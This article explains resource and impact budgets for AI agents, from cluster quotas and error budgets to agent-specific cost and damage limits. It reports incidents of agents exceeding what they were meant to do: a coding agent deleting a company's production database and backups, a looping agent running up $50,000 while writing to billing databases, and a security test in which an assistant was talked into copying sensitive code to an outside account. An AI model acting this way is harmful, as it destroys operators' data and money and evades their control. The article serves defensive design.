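# Enforceable resource and impact budgets for deployed AI systems

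## Background: how shared computing limits its users

A budget for a deployed AI system limits what the system may consume or what it may change in the world. Resource budgets limit its use of money, computing time, calls to software tools, and tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and bill language model use. Impact budgets limit changes or losses outside the system, such as payments, deletions and messages. Both matter most for agents, AI models that repeatedly choose an action, carry it out through a tool and read the result before choosing the next.

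A shop might use an AI agent to handle 1,000 customer-service tickets a day. The agent can send email and refund up to $200 per ticket, and the shop pays for every call to the model. The $200 rule does not limit the day's total refunds, the model bill or the number of emails. The shop must set those limits and find a way to enforce them.

Operators of shared computers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They run clusters, pools of machines that many customers use at once, because sharing saves hardware. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) found in simulations that Google would need 20–150% more machines if it moved each user with at least 100 TiB of memory in use onto separate ones. But sharing also means that one customer's runaway program can take memory or processor time that another customer was counting on.

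### Targets and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) is a numerical target for how well a service must perform over a stated period, or window. Performance is measured by an indicator, such as the share of requests that succeed. Averaging over a long window can hide short bursts of load. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a system that serves 200 requests per second in even-numbered seconds and none in the others. Its average load is 100 requests per second, half its load in the busy seconds.

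The chapter advises against a target of 100%, which slows down new releases and pushes engineers towards expensive, overcautious designs. An operator who settles for less has accepted some failure in advance, and the accepted amount is the error budget:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of events

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) calculates that a service with a 99.9% target and 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. The same calculation works for time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% availability permits 43.2 minutes of failure. At 99.99%, the availability that Verma and colleagues report for Borg's central controller, the allowance is 4.3 minutes. At 90%, it is three days a month, according to the availability table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). One 43-minute outage uses as much of the allowance as 43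 one-minute outages, though customers may experience them very differently.

Under Thurgood's policy, a team that exceeds its budget halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and highest-priority repairs, until the service is back within its SLO. The reasoning is that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a postmortem. Disputes over the calculations go to the chief technology officer.

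An error budget is an agreement among people. After the thousand-and-first error, the service keeps answering requests and failing some of them, and no component refuses requests because the budget has run out. Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls a target whose importance nobody has agreed on "an SLO without teeth", and its conditions for using error budgets include a formal commitment by the organisation to base decisions on them.

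### Quotas, rate limits and admission control

A quota caps the amount of a resource that one customer may hold or use. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a service with 10,000 processors whose operator lets Gmail and Calendar use up to 4,000 CPU seconds per second each, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000, with 500 for every other user. The four named quotas add up to 13,000, more than the 10,000 CPU seconds per second that the processors can supply. The operator assumes that the customers will not all reach their limits at once, so these quotas restrain a misbehaving customer but do not guarantee that everyone can use their full share. Google counts CPU seconds because some requests need much more CPU time than others, and a new software version can suddenly change how much a request needs.

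A rate limit caps the speed of use. The usual rule is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits and have nothing to do with units of text. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits per unit of time until it is full. Each unit of work that passes removes one permit, and work that arrives to find too few permits breaks the limit. The most that can pass in any interval of length t follows directly. The bucket holds at most b permits at the start, it gains at most rt during the interval, and it can never go below zero, so:

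units admitted ≤ b + rt

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives the example of a full bucket of four permits that gains one permit every 3 milliseconds. Packets arrive at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 milliseconds. The first five pass, but the sixth exceeds the limit because only two-thirds of a permit is available. This matches the formula, which allows 4 + 5/3, or about 5.7, packets in 5 milliseconds, so at most five whole packets can pass.

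The operator can then delay the sixth packet, drop it, or mark it and send it on, so that later routers can treat it worse. Only delaying or dropping the packet keeps traffic within the bound at that point in the network.

The bound grows with t, so a rate limit is a poor substitute for a cap on the total. A bucket that holds 20 permits and gains 10 a minute admits at most 620 units in an hour, but up to 14,420 in a day. Operators who care about the total also need a quota for the period. Many operators also put two buckets in sequence, a small one to limit the peak rate and a larger one to limit the long-run average.

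Admission control means deciding before work starts whether to accept it, given what the operator has already committed. Google found that rejecting a request that needs only a quick lookup in memory takes almost as much computing as serving it, so a flood of requests can overload a server even if it spends nearly all its time rejecting them. Google therefore has client programs reject some requests themselves. Each client compares the number of requests it attempted in the last two minutes with the number the server accepted, and starts dropping new ones once it has attempted about twice as many as were accepted.

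Clients also have a retry budget, which limits them to three attempts per request and keeps retries below 10% of their traffic. In Google's worst-case example, the three-attempt limit alone would let traffic grow to almost three times its original level, and adding the 10% limit holds it to about 1.1 times. Both schemes depend on client software that follows the rules, which is easier to arrange when the same company writes both the clients and the servers.

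### One job from submission to shutdown

Borg is Google's system for assigning programs to its machines. A user submits a job, which consists of one or more tasks running the same program, and sets each task's limits by stating how much processor time, memory and disk it may need.

Borg first checks the resources a job requests against the user's quota, which lists how much of each resource the user may request at a given priority for a given period. Verma and colleagues give the example of 20 TiB of memory at production priority until the end of July in one cell, a group of machines that Borg manages as a unit. If the quota is too small, Borg rejects the job on submission. Google never grants more production-priority quota than a cell has physical capacity, so a production job within its quota should be able to run. At the lowest priority every user has infinite quota, so jobs always pass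 the check but may then wait in the queue because no machine has room.

Next the scheduler looks for machines with enough room and picks one. It counts space used by lower-priority tasks as available. If Borg needs that space, it kills only as many of those tasks as necessary, starting with the lowest priority, and puts them back in the queue.

Once a task is running, Borg normally kills it if it tries to use more memory or disk than its owner requested, and slows it down if it tries to use more processor time. This is because Borg can take back processor time by giving a task fewer cycles, but generally cannot recover memory without killing the task that holds it. Most tasks may still exceed their processor limit when the machine has spare capacity, and only 5% of the tasks that need fast responses turn this option off.

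A task can register for a warning before Borg kills it, so that it can save its state and finish current requests. The warning arrives about 80% of the time. Google can tolerate the missing warnings because Borg restarts evicted tasks elsewhere and the applications are designed to handle interruptions.

Early versions of Borg checked memory and disk use after the fact and killed tasks that exceeded their limits. Rogue tasks still slowed others on the same machine, so some users inflated their requests to keep other people's tasks off their machines. Borg now runs every task inside a container, an enclosure whose limits the operating system's kernel applies directly. To recover capacity that users request and leave idle, Borg also keeps a reservation for each task. The reservation starts equal to the limit and, after 300 seconds, falls slowly towards actual use plus a safety margin. Borg lends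 the difference between the limit and the reservation to work that can tolerate interruption.

Kubernetes, an open-source cluster manager that many of Borg's engineers helped build, applies the same idea to teams. An administrator gives each team a namespace, a separate compartment of the cluster, and attaches a ResourceQuota to it. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* describes an example cluster with 32 GiB of memory and 16 cores. Team A gets 20 GiB and 10 cores, team B gets 10 GiB and 4 cores, and the administrator holds the remaining 2 GiB and 2 cores in reserve.

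Suppose team A's programs already request 18 GiB and the team submits a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules, requesting 3 GiB more. This would bring the total to 21 GiB, so Kubernetes rejects the pod with the error code 403 Forbidden and a message naming the constraint, even if team B is using nothing. It may also reject a pod that states no memory figure, since the quota would have nothing to count. *Policies*, from Kubernetes, explains that an administrator can avoid this with a LimitRange, a rule that fills in default figures for pods that lack them.

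For each quota, Kubernetes records the hard limit and the total counted against it. For memory and processor time, it counts the amounts that pods request, so a pod that requests 3 GiB of memory and uses 1 GiB still takes 3 GiB from the team's quota.

Lowering the quota does not affect existing pods. Anyone with permission to edit or delete the quota can lift the limit, so the Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to restrict that permission. If someone extends the cluster with a separate server for new kinds of object, that server has to apply quotas to those objects because the core system does not.

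### A budget for disruption

A PodDisruptionBudget is the closest thing in a Kubernetes cluster to an impact budget, since it limits disruption rather than resource consumption. It caps how many copies of an application can be down at once because of voluntary disruptions, which are deliberate actions such as emptying a machine for repair.

Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes an application with three copies on three machines and a budget that requires two copies to be available. An administrator empties the first machine for an upgrade, so Kubernetes evicts the copy there and starts a replacement elsewhere. If the administrator moves on to the second machine before the replacement is ready, the eviction fails because it would leave only one copy running. Maintenance tools request evictions through the Eviction API, which rejects such a request with the error code 429 Too Many Requests, according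 to Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction*. The tool then waits and tries again.

The budget cannot prevent involuntary disruptions such as hardware failure, an operating system kernel crash, a network split, or the accidental deletion of a virtual machine. These still count against the budget, so after a hardware failure takes out one copy, a planned eviction of another has to wait. When a machine runs short of memory or disk, the program that manages it removes pods to protect the machine, and Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction* states that the program disregards the disruption budget when it does so.

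The budget limits only evictions requested through the Eviction API, so some deliberate actions also escape it. An administrator can bypass it by deleting a pod or a whole application directly. Rolling upgrades, which replace an application's copies a few at a time, bypass it too, although the pods they take down count against the budget. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563*, a proposal for a richer eviction interface, describes the current arrangement as sufficient only in basic scenarios.

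### Targets, alerts and hard limits

The word "limit" can refer to a target, an alert or a hard limit, and these work very differently. If a monthly spending figure of $10,000 is a target, someone compares it with the bill at the end of the month. If it is an alert, the system sends a message when spending reaches, say, $8,000, but spending continues. If it is a hard limit, some component refuses any request that would take the total past $10,000. Targets and alerts are both soft limits because they stop nothing unless a person steps in.

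The terms products use for limits do not reliably show which limits are hard. An administrator can set the same Kubernetes admission rule to block, audit or warn, and the rule is a hard limit only when set to block. Kubernetes's "soft" eviction thresholds still lead to the removal of pods after a grace period. Google's error budget is a target with a policy that people carry out, rather than a hard limit.

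Hard limits also differ in when they act. A Kubernetes quota blocks new pods that would exceed it but doesn't affect running ones, while Borg's memory limit acts on a task as it runs. To contain a program that has already started, an operator needs a limit like Borg's.

### Four assumptions behind cluster limits

Cluster limits work because the programs under them meet four conditions most of the time.

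The owner of a job declares its needs in advance. Borg and Kubernetes both use these declared figures to decide whether to admit a job, so they cannot account for a job that has none. The figures need not be accurate, but the owner must be able to name a ceiling before the work begins. Borg's users habitually request too much, which leaves hardware idle, and Borg lends some of it to other jobs.

The system also meters nearly all use. A task gets its memory and processor time through the operating system's kernel, so the kernel can count what the task takes and refuse more. Memory bandwidth and shared processor caches are exceptions, and Verma and colleagues found that tasks on Borg still interfere with one another through them, even when every task has its own container.

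Stopping a job does little harm because a killed task can usually restart on another machine, losing little beyond its unfinished work. The median Borg task takes about 25 seconds to start. An operator who can kill a task at any moment can set strict limits and rely on rough estimates, because a wrong decision only means restarting the task.

Finally, when a program that only computes uses too many resources, it harms only shared capacity. It slows neighbouring tasks or crowds them out, and its memory is free again once Borg kills it. But stopping an agent like the shop's does not undo the refunds and emails it has already sent.

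## What changes when the workload chooses its own actions

A program on a cluster follows steps that its developers wrote, while an agent works out its steps as it goes. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls this the difference between executing a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and generating one. Foster's example of execution is a Kubernetes operator, a program that corrects part of a cluster when it drifts from the state the administrator asked for. The operator may run for a long time without human help, but a developer chose its corrections before deployment. An agent gets a goal in ordinary language and sometimes pursues it by combining tools in ways nobody foresaw.

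Planning software is hard to classify as either a fixed procedure or an agent because, like an agent, it produces plans at runtime. Foster mentions the Remote Agent, which planned for a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. But a classical planner searches within a model that engineers wrote, which lists the possible states and what each action does. An agent often has no such model, and must judge while acting what a tool will do and whether it can reverse the effects. Foster therefore treats the distinction as a matter of degree, with planners somewhere in between.

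Someone setting a limit for a Kubernetes operator can work out the worst case by reading the operator's policy, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs. This weakens all four assumptions behind cluster limits, some more than others.

### Declaring needs in advance

The owner of a Borg job sets a resource limit before the job starts. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much an agent's token use varies between runs of the same problem, which makes such a limit hard to set in advance. They ran eight models four times on each of 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in software projects. On average, a model's longest run of a problem, measured in tokens, used about twice as many as its shortest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. The problems that used the most tokens also varied the most from run to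 run.

Part of the reason is that the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds c tokens to the history, then over n steps the model reads about

input tokens = c × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, 50 steps use 2.55 million input tokens and 100 steps use 10.1 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the cost. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but Bai and colleagues found that input still dominated the cost.

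The extra spending did little for accuracy, which rose modestly from the cheapest run of a problem to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, with a difference of under 500,000 tokens per problem for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task. A ceiling that cuts off the costliest runs may therefore lose less useful work than their cost suggests.

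Human estimates of task difficulty are a weak guide to setting that ceiling. Of the problems that experts expected to take a developer more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average problem they expected to take under 15 minutes.

The models did not predict their own token use well either. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run commands, then asked it to estimate how many tokens a fix would take instead of making the fix. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so the predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation. All eight models underestimated their use. For GPT-5.2, the estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, but for two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much. Newer models have since replaced all eight, and the correlation rose with each generation of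 Claude Sonnet, so current models may do better.

There may also be better ways to predict cost than asking the agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task, and that careful specification substantially reduces token use on some tasks. An operator can always set a ceiling, but one high enough for nearly every run may be many times what a typical run needs.

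Memory poses the same problem on a scale of seconds. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in containers without resource limits, using two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so, but tool calls temporarily raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB. Memory use depended more on the command than on the tool that ran it. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, while the heaviest 5% of test runs added at least 518 MB with one of the two models. Processor use averaged 13.2% of one core with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% with GLM-4.7-Flash, but peaks exceeded 175%.

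In the most extreme task, memory averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, a ratio of 15.4. A container has one hard memory limit for everything inside it. If the operator sets that limit near the peak, more than 90% of the memory sits idle most of the time. If the limit is near the average, the kernel kills a process when the agent starts a large test. The ratio comes from a single task, so it doesn't show what is typical.

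Zheng and colleagues built a prototype that gives each tool call its own resource limit and slows or freezes any call that exceeds it, instead of killing the call. The agent can also declare whether its next call will need a lot of memory, which is presumably easier to predict than the resources a whole task will use. They replayed three recorded workloads that together needed about 1,233 MB on a system with 1,100 MB available. The system killed one of them without the prototype, but all three finished with it. Because the workloads were recordings, the experiment tested the throttling but not the agent's declarations or its responses to feedback.

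### Performance targets for a whole task

Unpredictable needs also complicate service level objectives. Model providers often set targets for single requests, such as the time before the first token appears. That suits a person waiting for a reply, but an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task, and a tolerable delay on each can add up to an intolerable one. A fixed deadline for the task is no better, according to Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*. Agent tasks last anywhere from seconds to hours, so a deadline would confuse long tasks with delayed ones. They use slowdown instead:

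slowdown = (running time on shared machines + waiting time) / running time alone

The target is a slowdown of at most 5. A ticket whose model calls would take 40 seconds on an otherwise idle machine is allowed 200 seconds, and one whose calls would take 10 minutes is allowed 50 minutes. Time spent running tools doesn't count. The error budget is measured in tasks, so if the shop wants 95% of its 1,000 daily tickets to meet the target, 50 tickets a day may miss it.

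The time a task would take alone can't be measured directly on a shared machine. Lee and colleagues time the model in isolation on inputs of various sizes, then add up the expected time for each step as the agent completes it. In their tests, the average error was below 2%. Because the calculation uses only completed work, it doesn't require forecasting how long the agent will continue. Their scheduler, Duru, gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind their fair share. In a simulation using 48 hours of GitHub Copilot traffic, 97.4% of tasks met the target under Duru, compared with 93.4% under Nvidia's Dynamo. Duru also needed fewer processors, an average of 76 instead of 89.

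Measuring whole tasks can also reveal delays that an efficient scheduler causes. If a server keeps an agent's context in memory while the agent waits for a tool, that agent can resume quickly, but others may have to wait for space. In one test with 100 agents, this practice reduced the median slowdown, relative to a fair share of the machine, from 1.4 to 1.0, but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7.

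A slowdown target measures the service the agent receives, not what the agent does with it. If the shop's agent repeats a useless call 300 times, the repeats increase both the task's actual time and the time it would take if it ran alone, so the task can still meet the target. The shop would also need a limit on calls or total time, and a measure of whether the agent resolved the ticket.

### Metering effects as well as use

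An operator can count model calls easily because each one passes through the provider's servers, but cost data may arrive late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records a model call in the activity log within minutes, while the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later. A mechanism meant to stop an agent that can spend its whole budget in an hour therefore has to count calls or tokens as the agent uses them, rather than wait for the bill.

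Counting tokens still reveals little about the agent's effects. The shop's agent needs about as many tokens to refund $200 as to refund $5. If it gave every ticket one full refund, it would pay out $200,000 in a day, with an ordinary model bill and every refund within the rule. No kernel counts refunds as it counts memory, so the shop has to count them itself, where the payments happen. For effects without an obvious unit, such as a deleted customer record, the shop must also decide how much each one counts against the budget.

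### Stopping an agent partway

Suppose the shop's agent handles a complaint by refunding the customer, sending an email and then closing the ticket. If a token limit stops it after the refund, the customer has the money but no explanation, and the ticket is still open. A replacement agent that sees only the open ticket may issue the refund again. Sending the email first does not help much, because the agent might then stop before issuing the refund it promised. A token limit can stop the agent at any of these points because it depends on the length of the conversation, not the state of the ticket.

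Restarting is also slower than on Borg. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time, and the average task took 5.8 minutes with one model and 10.8 with the other. Killing the process destroyed the context the agent had built up, and a new run might not follow the same path. In the same tests, three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. That is only one task, but repeated runs by Bai and colleagues also varied widely.

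An operator can avoid some of this loss by saving the conversation and files after each step, since most of an agent's context is text. But saving them can't undo an email the agent has already sent. Stopping an agent may also leave some of its work running. Foster notes that an agent may start child agents that outlive it, so the operator needs a way to find and stop those too.

### Work nobody requested

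A job on a cluster starts because a user submitted it, whereas an agent can create its own work. Foster describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment, notices something unusual, and responds by renting machines, running paid diagnostic tools or undoing recent changes. The owner may learn the cost only afterwards. The agent's actions can also cause harm well beyond the capacity it shares with other users.

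Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm. An agent reconciling anomalies in a financial services company's accounting ledger fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the trouble began when a formatting tool failed on a corrupted empty value in a record, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases. Other agents have caused overruns too, and one catalogue lists 63 such incidents.

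The calls cost a little over $3 each on average, so a limit on the price of a single call would probably not have caught the problem, which was the total cost. At the average rate of about 250 calls a minute, a hard limit of $1,000 on total spending would have stopped the agent after roughly 300 calls, in just over a minute. A billing report the next day would have come far too late to stop it.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends such a check before every paid call, and wants agents to stop and ask a person when a tool fails in a way they cannot resolve. But 300 calls could still do a lot of damage to a billing database. To address that, Churchill suggests letting the agent only propose corrections and having a person or a second check apply them.

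### How much has to change

Foster concludes from failures like these that agents need budgets instead of limits. Foster defines a limit as a figure imposed from outside regardless of the program's goal, and a budget as a constraint that the agent itself reasons about, weighing the resources a goal requires against its value. An agent might reasonably use more resources on an important task. When it runs low, it should simplify its approach or ask for more rather than fail abruptly. Foster also calls for anticipatory enforcement, mechanisms that predict use and step in before the budget runs out, because killing a process after it crosses a limit may be too late to prevent an irreversible action.

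There is a strong case for acting early, and it does not require forecasting the whole task, which Bai and colleagues found models do badly. A mechanism can compare what the next action would use with what remains in the budget. The case for relying on the agent's own reasoning is weaker, because a budget that nothing outside the agent applies is a soft limit, and an agent in a loop may be unable to notice that it is exceeding its budget. Foster offers a research agenda and has not built a system to test these ideas.

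It can also be argued that much less needs to change. A kernel can cap a container at 1 GB regardless of why a program requests more, and a payment service can refuse every refund after the first $2,000 of the day regardless of how the agent arrived at the request. Foster concedes that an agent's permissions, interfaces and computing power still limit what it can do. Ordinary limits also work on uncooperative callers. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker with access to a company's cloud account sent nearly 200,000 model requests in two minutes before throttling limited further use. The same throttling would have limited an agent, though only after it had let through a large number of requests.

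This view is right about whatever the limit counts, but harm can still occur within the limit. In a test that Help Net Security also reports, Mandiant's staff convinced a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code to a GitHub account that the testers controlled. This did not breach the company's restriction on which sites the assistant could reach, because GitHub was on the approved list.

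A rule against copying code to outside accounts would have stopped it, but somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand. Developers can read an ordinary program's code to see which effects they need to limit, but for an agent they have to consider everything its tools and permissions allow, including actions unrelated to its task.

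## Choosing what to count and setting the number

A limit controls only what it counts, so whoever sets a budget has to choose a unit before a number. Each common unit leaves something out, as the example of the shop's agent shows.

| Unit | What a limit on it bounds | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Call a paid address-checking service 500 times |
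| Money spent | The total bill, if the ledger includes every charge | Send 1,000 wrong emails, which cost almost nothing |
| Tool calls | The number of separate actions | Run one script that emails every customer |
| Time | How long the agent runs | Issue 50 refunds in a minute |
| Sub-agents running at once | How fast spending can multiply | Start one sub-agent after another all night |
| Records changed | How many customers or orders are affected | Delete the most important record |
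| Money moved | Direct financial loss | Email one customer's address to another |

Tokens are easy to count, but they do not all cost the same. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable software, gives each run a budget of 5 million weighted tokens and a time limit of 10 hours. An ordinary input token counts as one, an output token as two, and a cached input token, which the provider has recently processed, as 0.1. A run that reads 100,000 cached and 20,000 new tokens and writes 5,000 therefore uses 40,000 weighted tokens. A run that reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 25,000 uses 150,000, although both runs handle 125,000 raw tokens. The time limit matters because each agent also has a graphics processor (GPU), which it could keep busy for hours without using any tokens.

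An operator that runs models on its own GPUs may care more about GPU time than token costs. In *Serve Now or Improve Later*, Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agent systems that use spare GPU time to improve themselves, for instance by writing a small program to handle a recurring type of request. In one test, such programs cut token costs to 26% of the level without them but raised active GPU time to 186%. They would help an operator stay within a token budget but push it over a GPU budget.

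Money puts model and tool costs on one scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the cost of a task as:

cost = Σᵢ (p_in × n_in,i + p_out × n_out,i) + Σⱼ cⱼ

Here n_in,i and n_out,i are the input and output tokens of model call i, p_in and p_out are the prices per token, and cⱼ is the price of tool call j. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10. A ticket that takes 48,000 input tokens, 3,000 output tokens and two address checks at 1.2 cents each then costs 15 cents.

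A money limit works only if something supplies the prices. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library that tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops a run when the budget for any of them runs out. The library counts tokens and tool calls but has no model prices, so the application has to report the dollar amounts. Version 0.0.3 did not enforce an exhausted dollar budget, but version 0.0.4 fixed this.

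The bill for model usage also leaves out staff time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) includes review, rework and incidents in the cost of software that agents write, and proposes limiting an agent's autonomy by money, risk and human attention together. If the shop pays 5 cents in fees for a ticket that also takes an employee ten minutes, the employee's wages for those minutes are the larger cost.

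Tool calls need a definition before anyone can count them. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide a shared budget among problems, counts each action that does problem-solving computation as one unit and does not count routine file operations. This rule suits a test of reasoning, but in a deployment a routine file operation can overwrite customer data.

### One cheap call can do great damage

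In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder said a single API call to the cloud provider did all the damage, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports. The provider later recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

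No practical limit on tokens, money or time would have prevented this, because the call used so little of each. A limit on calls bounds the damage only if something also bounds the damage from each call:

total impact ≤ number of calls × largest impact of one call

The shop's agent can refund at most $200 per ticket, so a limit of 50 refunded tickets a day keeps daily refunds to $10,000. But if one call can delete the customer database, any limit that allows even one call allows the deletion. The shop has to remove that permission or limit a more direct measure of damage, such as the number of records or dollars affected.

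Microsoft's Entra Connect, which copies a company's user accounts to Microsoft's cloud, limits how many records one update can delete. By default, it rejects the whole update, before deleting anything, if it contains more than 500 deletions. Microsoft advises customers to fit the threshold to the size of their organisation, and to raise it rather than turn it off if they often need large deletions. Entra Connect can reject the whole update because it has the full list of deletions in advance. An agent that deletes records one at a time may delete 500 before anything shows that it is making a mistake. The limit also counts every account equally, whether it is an abandoned test account or the finance director's.

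Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes how a business can limit the money moved by a payment card, per purchase or over a period. A new card without its own limits defaults to $500 a day. The running total can lag by up to 30 seconds, and tips or fees added later can push spending over the limit. These controls cover only card purchases, so the shop would need a separate limit on refunds.

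### Counting requests or estimated work

Google's quotas count CPU seconds rather than requests, and operators of agent systems face the same choice. Wei and colleagues compared two ways of admitting optional work that improves an agent system's answers but can delay users' requests. They capped either the number of jobs in progress or the jobs' total estimated work, using this estimate for each job:

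w = L_max + 0.0625P

L_max is the maximum number of tokens the model may write, and P is the number of tokens in the prompt. A job with a 1,600-token prompt and a maximum output of 500 tokens counts as 600 units, and a job a tenth of that size counts as 60. A work budget of 2,048 units admits three large jobs or 34 small ones, while a limit of four jobs admits four of either size.

The experiment ran 181 tasks under each setting, with a burst of traffic in the middle. On vLLM, a program for running language models, 2.21% of requests missed their deadlines with either a work budget of 2,048 or a count limit of four. Answer quality rose by 3.87 percentage points with the work budget and 2.76 with the count limit. On SGLang, a similar program, 1.10% of requests missed their deadlines with either setting, and quality rose by 2.76 points with the work budget and 2.21 with the count limit. The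 work budget used slightly fewer extra tokens than the count limit on vLLM and slightly more on SGLang. Raising the count limit to 12 increased missed deadlines to 12.15% on vLLM and 11.05% on SGLang.

The differences in quality amount to two tasks on vLLM and one on SGLang, from a single run of each setting, so they are weak evidence. A better reason to measure work instead of counting jobs is that a safe limit on the number of jobs has to assume every job is large, which wastes capacity when most are small. Counting is good enough where each item has its own ceiling, as the shop's refunds do.

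### Choosing the period

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a four-agent research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025. The charges averaged about $178 an hour and came to $47,000. The accounting agent that Mandiant described spent about as much in less than an hour.

A limit of $200 an hour would have stopped the accounting agent within about 15 seconds but never the research agents. A limit of $5,000 a month would have stopped the research agents after 28 hours. It would also have stopped the accounting agent, but only after about six minutes, leaving nothing for the month's ordinary work. An operator therefore often needs both a short window to limit bursts of spending and a long one to limit slow accumulation. Anthropic, for example, gives users of Claude for Government a five-hour limit and a seven-day limit that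 run at the same time.

Like a rate limit, a budget that resets after a short window allows a larger total the longer the system runs. Entra Connect runs every 30 minutes, and Microsoft applies the 500-deletion threshold to each run, so 48 runs could delete 24,000 accounts in a day without exceeding the threshold.

A window's reset time also matters. Stripe's daily limits restart at midnight UTC, so an agent with a $500 limit could spend $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. A rolling window, which always covers the previous 24 hours, prevents this, but the ledger has to record the time of every payment.

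A limit may also need to change with demand. Wei and colleagues gave background work a fixed share of a GPU while user traffic jumped from 4 to 40 requests a second and back. With a fixed share of 50%, between 38% and 84% of user requests failed or missed their deadlines, depending on the system. Shrinking the share during bursts allowed over 2.6 times as much background work as the best safe fixed share, with no failed or late requests in 12 runs.

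An alert can warn staff about fast spending before a long budget period ends. It is usually based on the burn rate, which is the rate of spending divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* sets one threshold at 2% of a 30-day budget spent in one hour. Thirty days have 720 hours, so the burn rate is 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. For a 30-day budget of $6,000, the threshold is $120 in one hour.

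The alert also checks the last five minutes, so it can clear soon after the problem ends. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* warns that alerts that continue long after a fix can confuse people or lead them to ignore problems. Google Cloud notes that short periods are unreliable when traffic is low. If the shop gets four tickets in an hour at night, one failure is a 25% error rate.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan combine several limits in an Agent Contract, a specification with seven parts:

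C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

- I is the input the agent receives, such as a ticket and an order number.
- O is the output it must produce, including the format and minimum quality.
- S is the set of skills and tools it may use.
- R is the set of resource limits.
- T is the start time and maximum duration.
- Φ is the set of success criteria, each with a weight. The agent succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a chosen threshold.
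- Ψ is the set of conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

R is a vector of separate limits, each with its own unit. Ye and Tan's example includes 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, 10 iterations and $5 in external costs. If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i used by time t and bᵢ is its budget, the agent must satisfy cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i. It cannot trade unused tokens for a 51st call. Ye and Tan measure how close the agent is to stopping by the largest share it has used of any resource or of its time allowance. An agent that has used 60,000 tokens and 45 calls is at 90%, unless it has used a larger share of another resource or of its time.

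The rules conflict when an agent has made exactly 50 of its 50 calls. The agent satisfies the constraint, but the contract also ends as violated because use has reached the budget. An implementer has to decide whether to allow the fiftieth call. The example also lists only things an agent consumes, so the shop would need to add an entry for refunds.

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, older Google models. In the code-review experiment, one agent wrote Python code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had a 50,000-token budget, at most three iterations, and prompts that reported how much of each they had used. Without one, they had no token limit, no usage reports and up to six iterations. The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and reduced the variance by a factor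 of 525. The success rate fell from 60.0% (42 problems) to 52.9% (37 problems), but the difference was not statistically significant.

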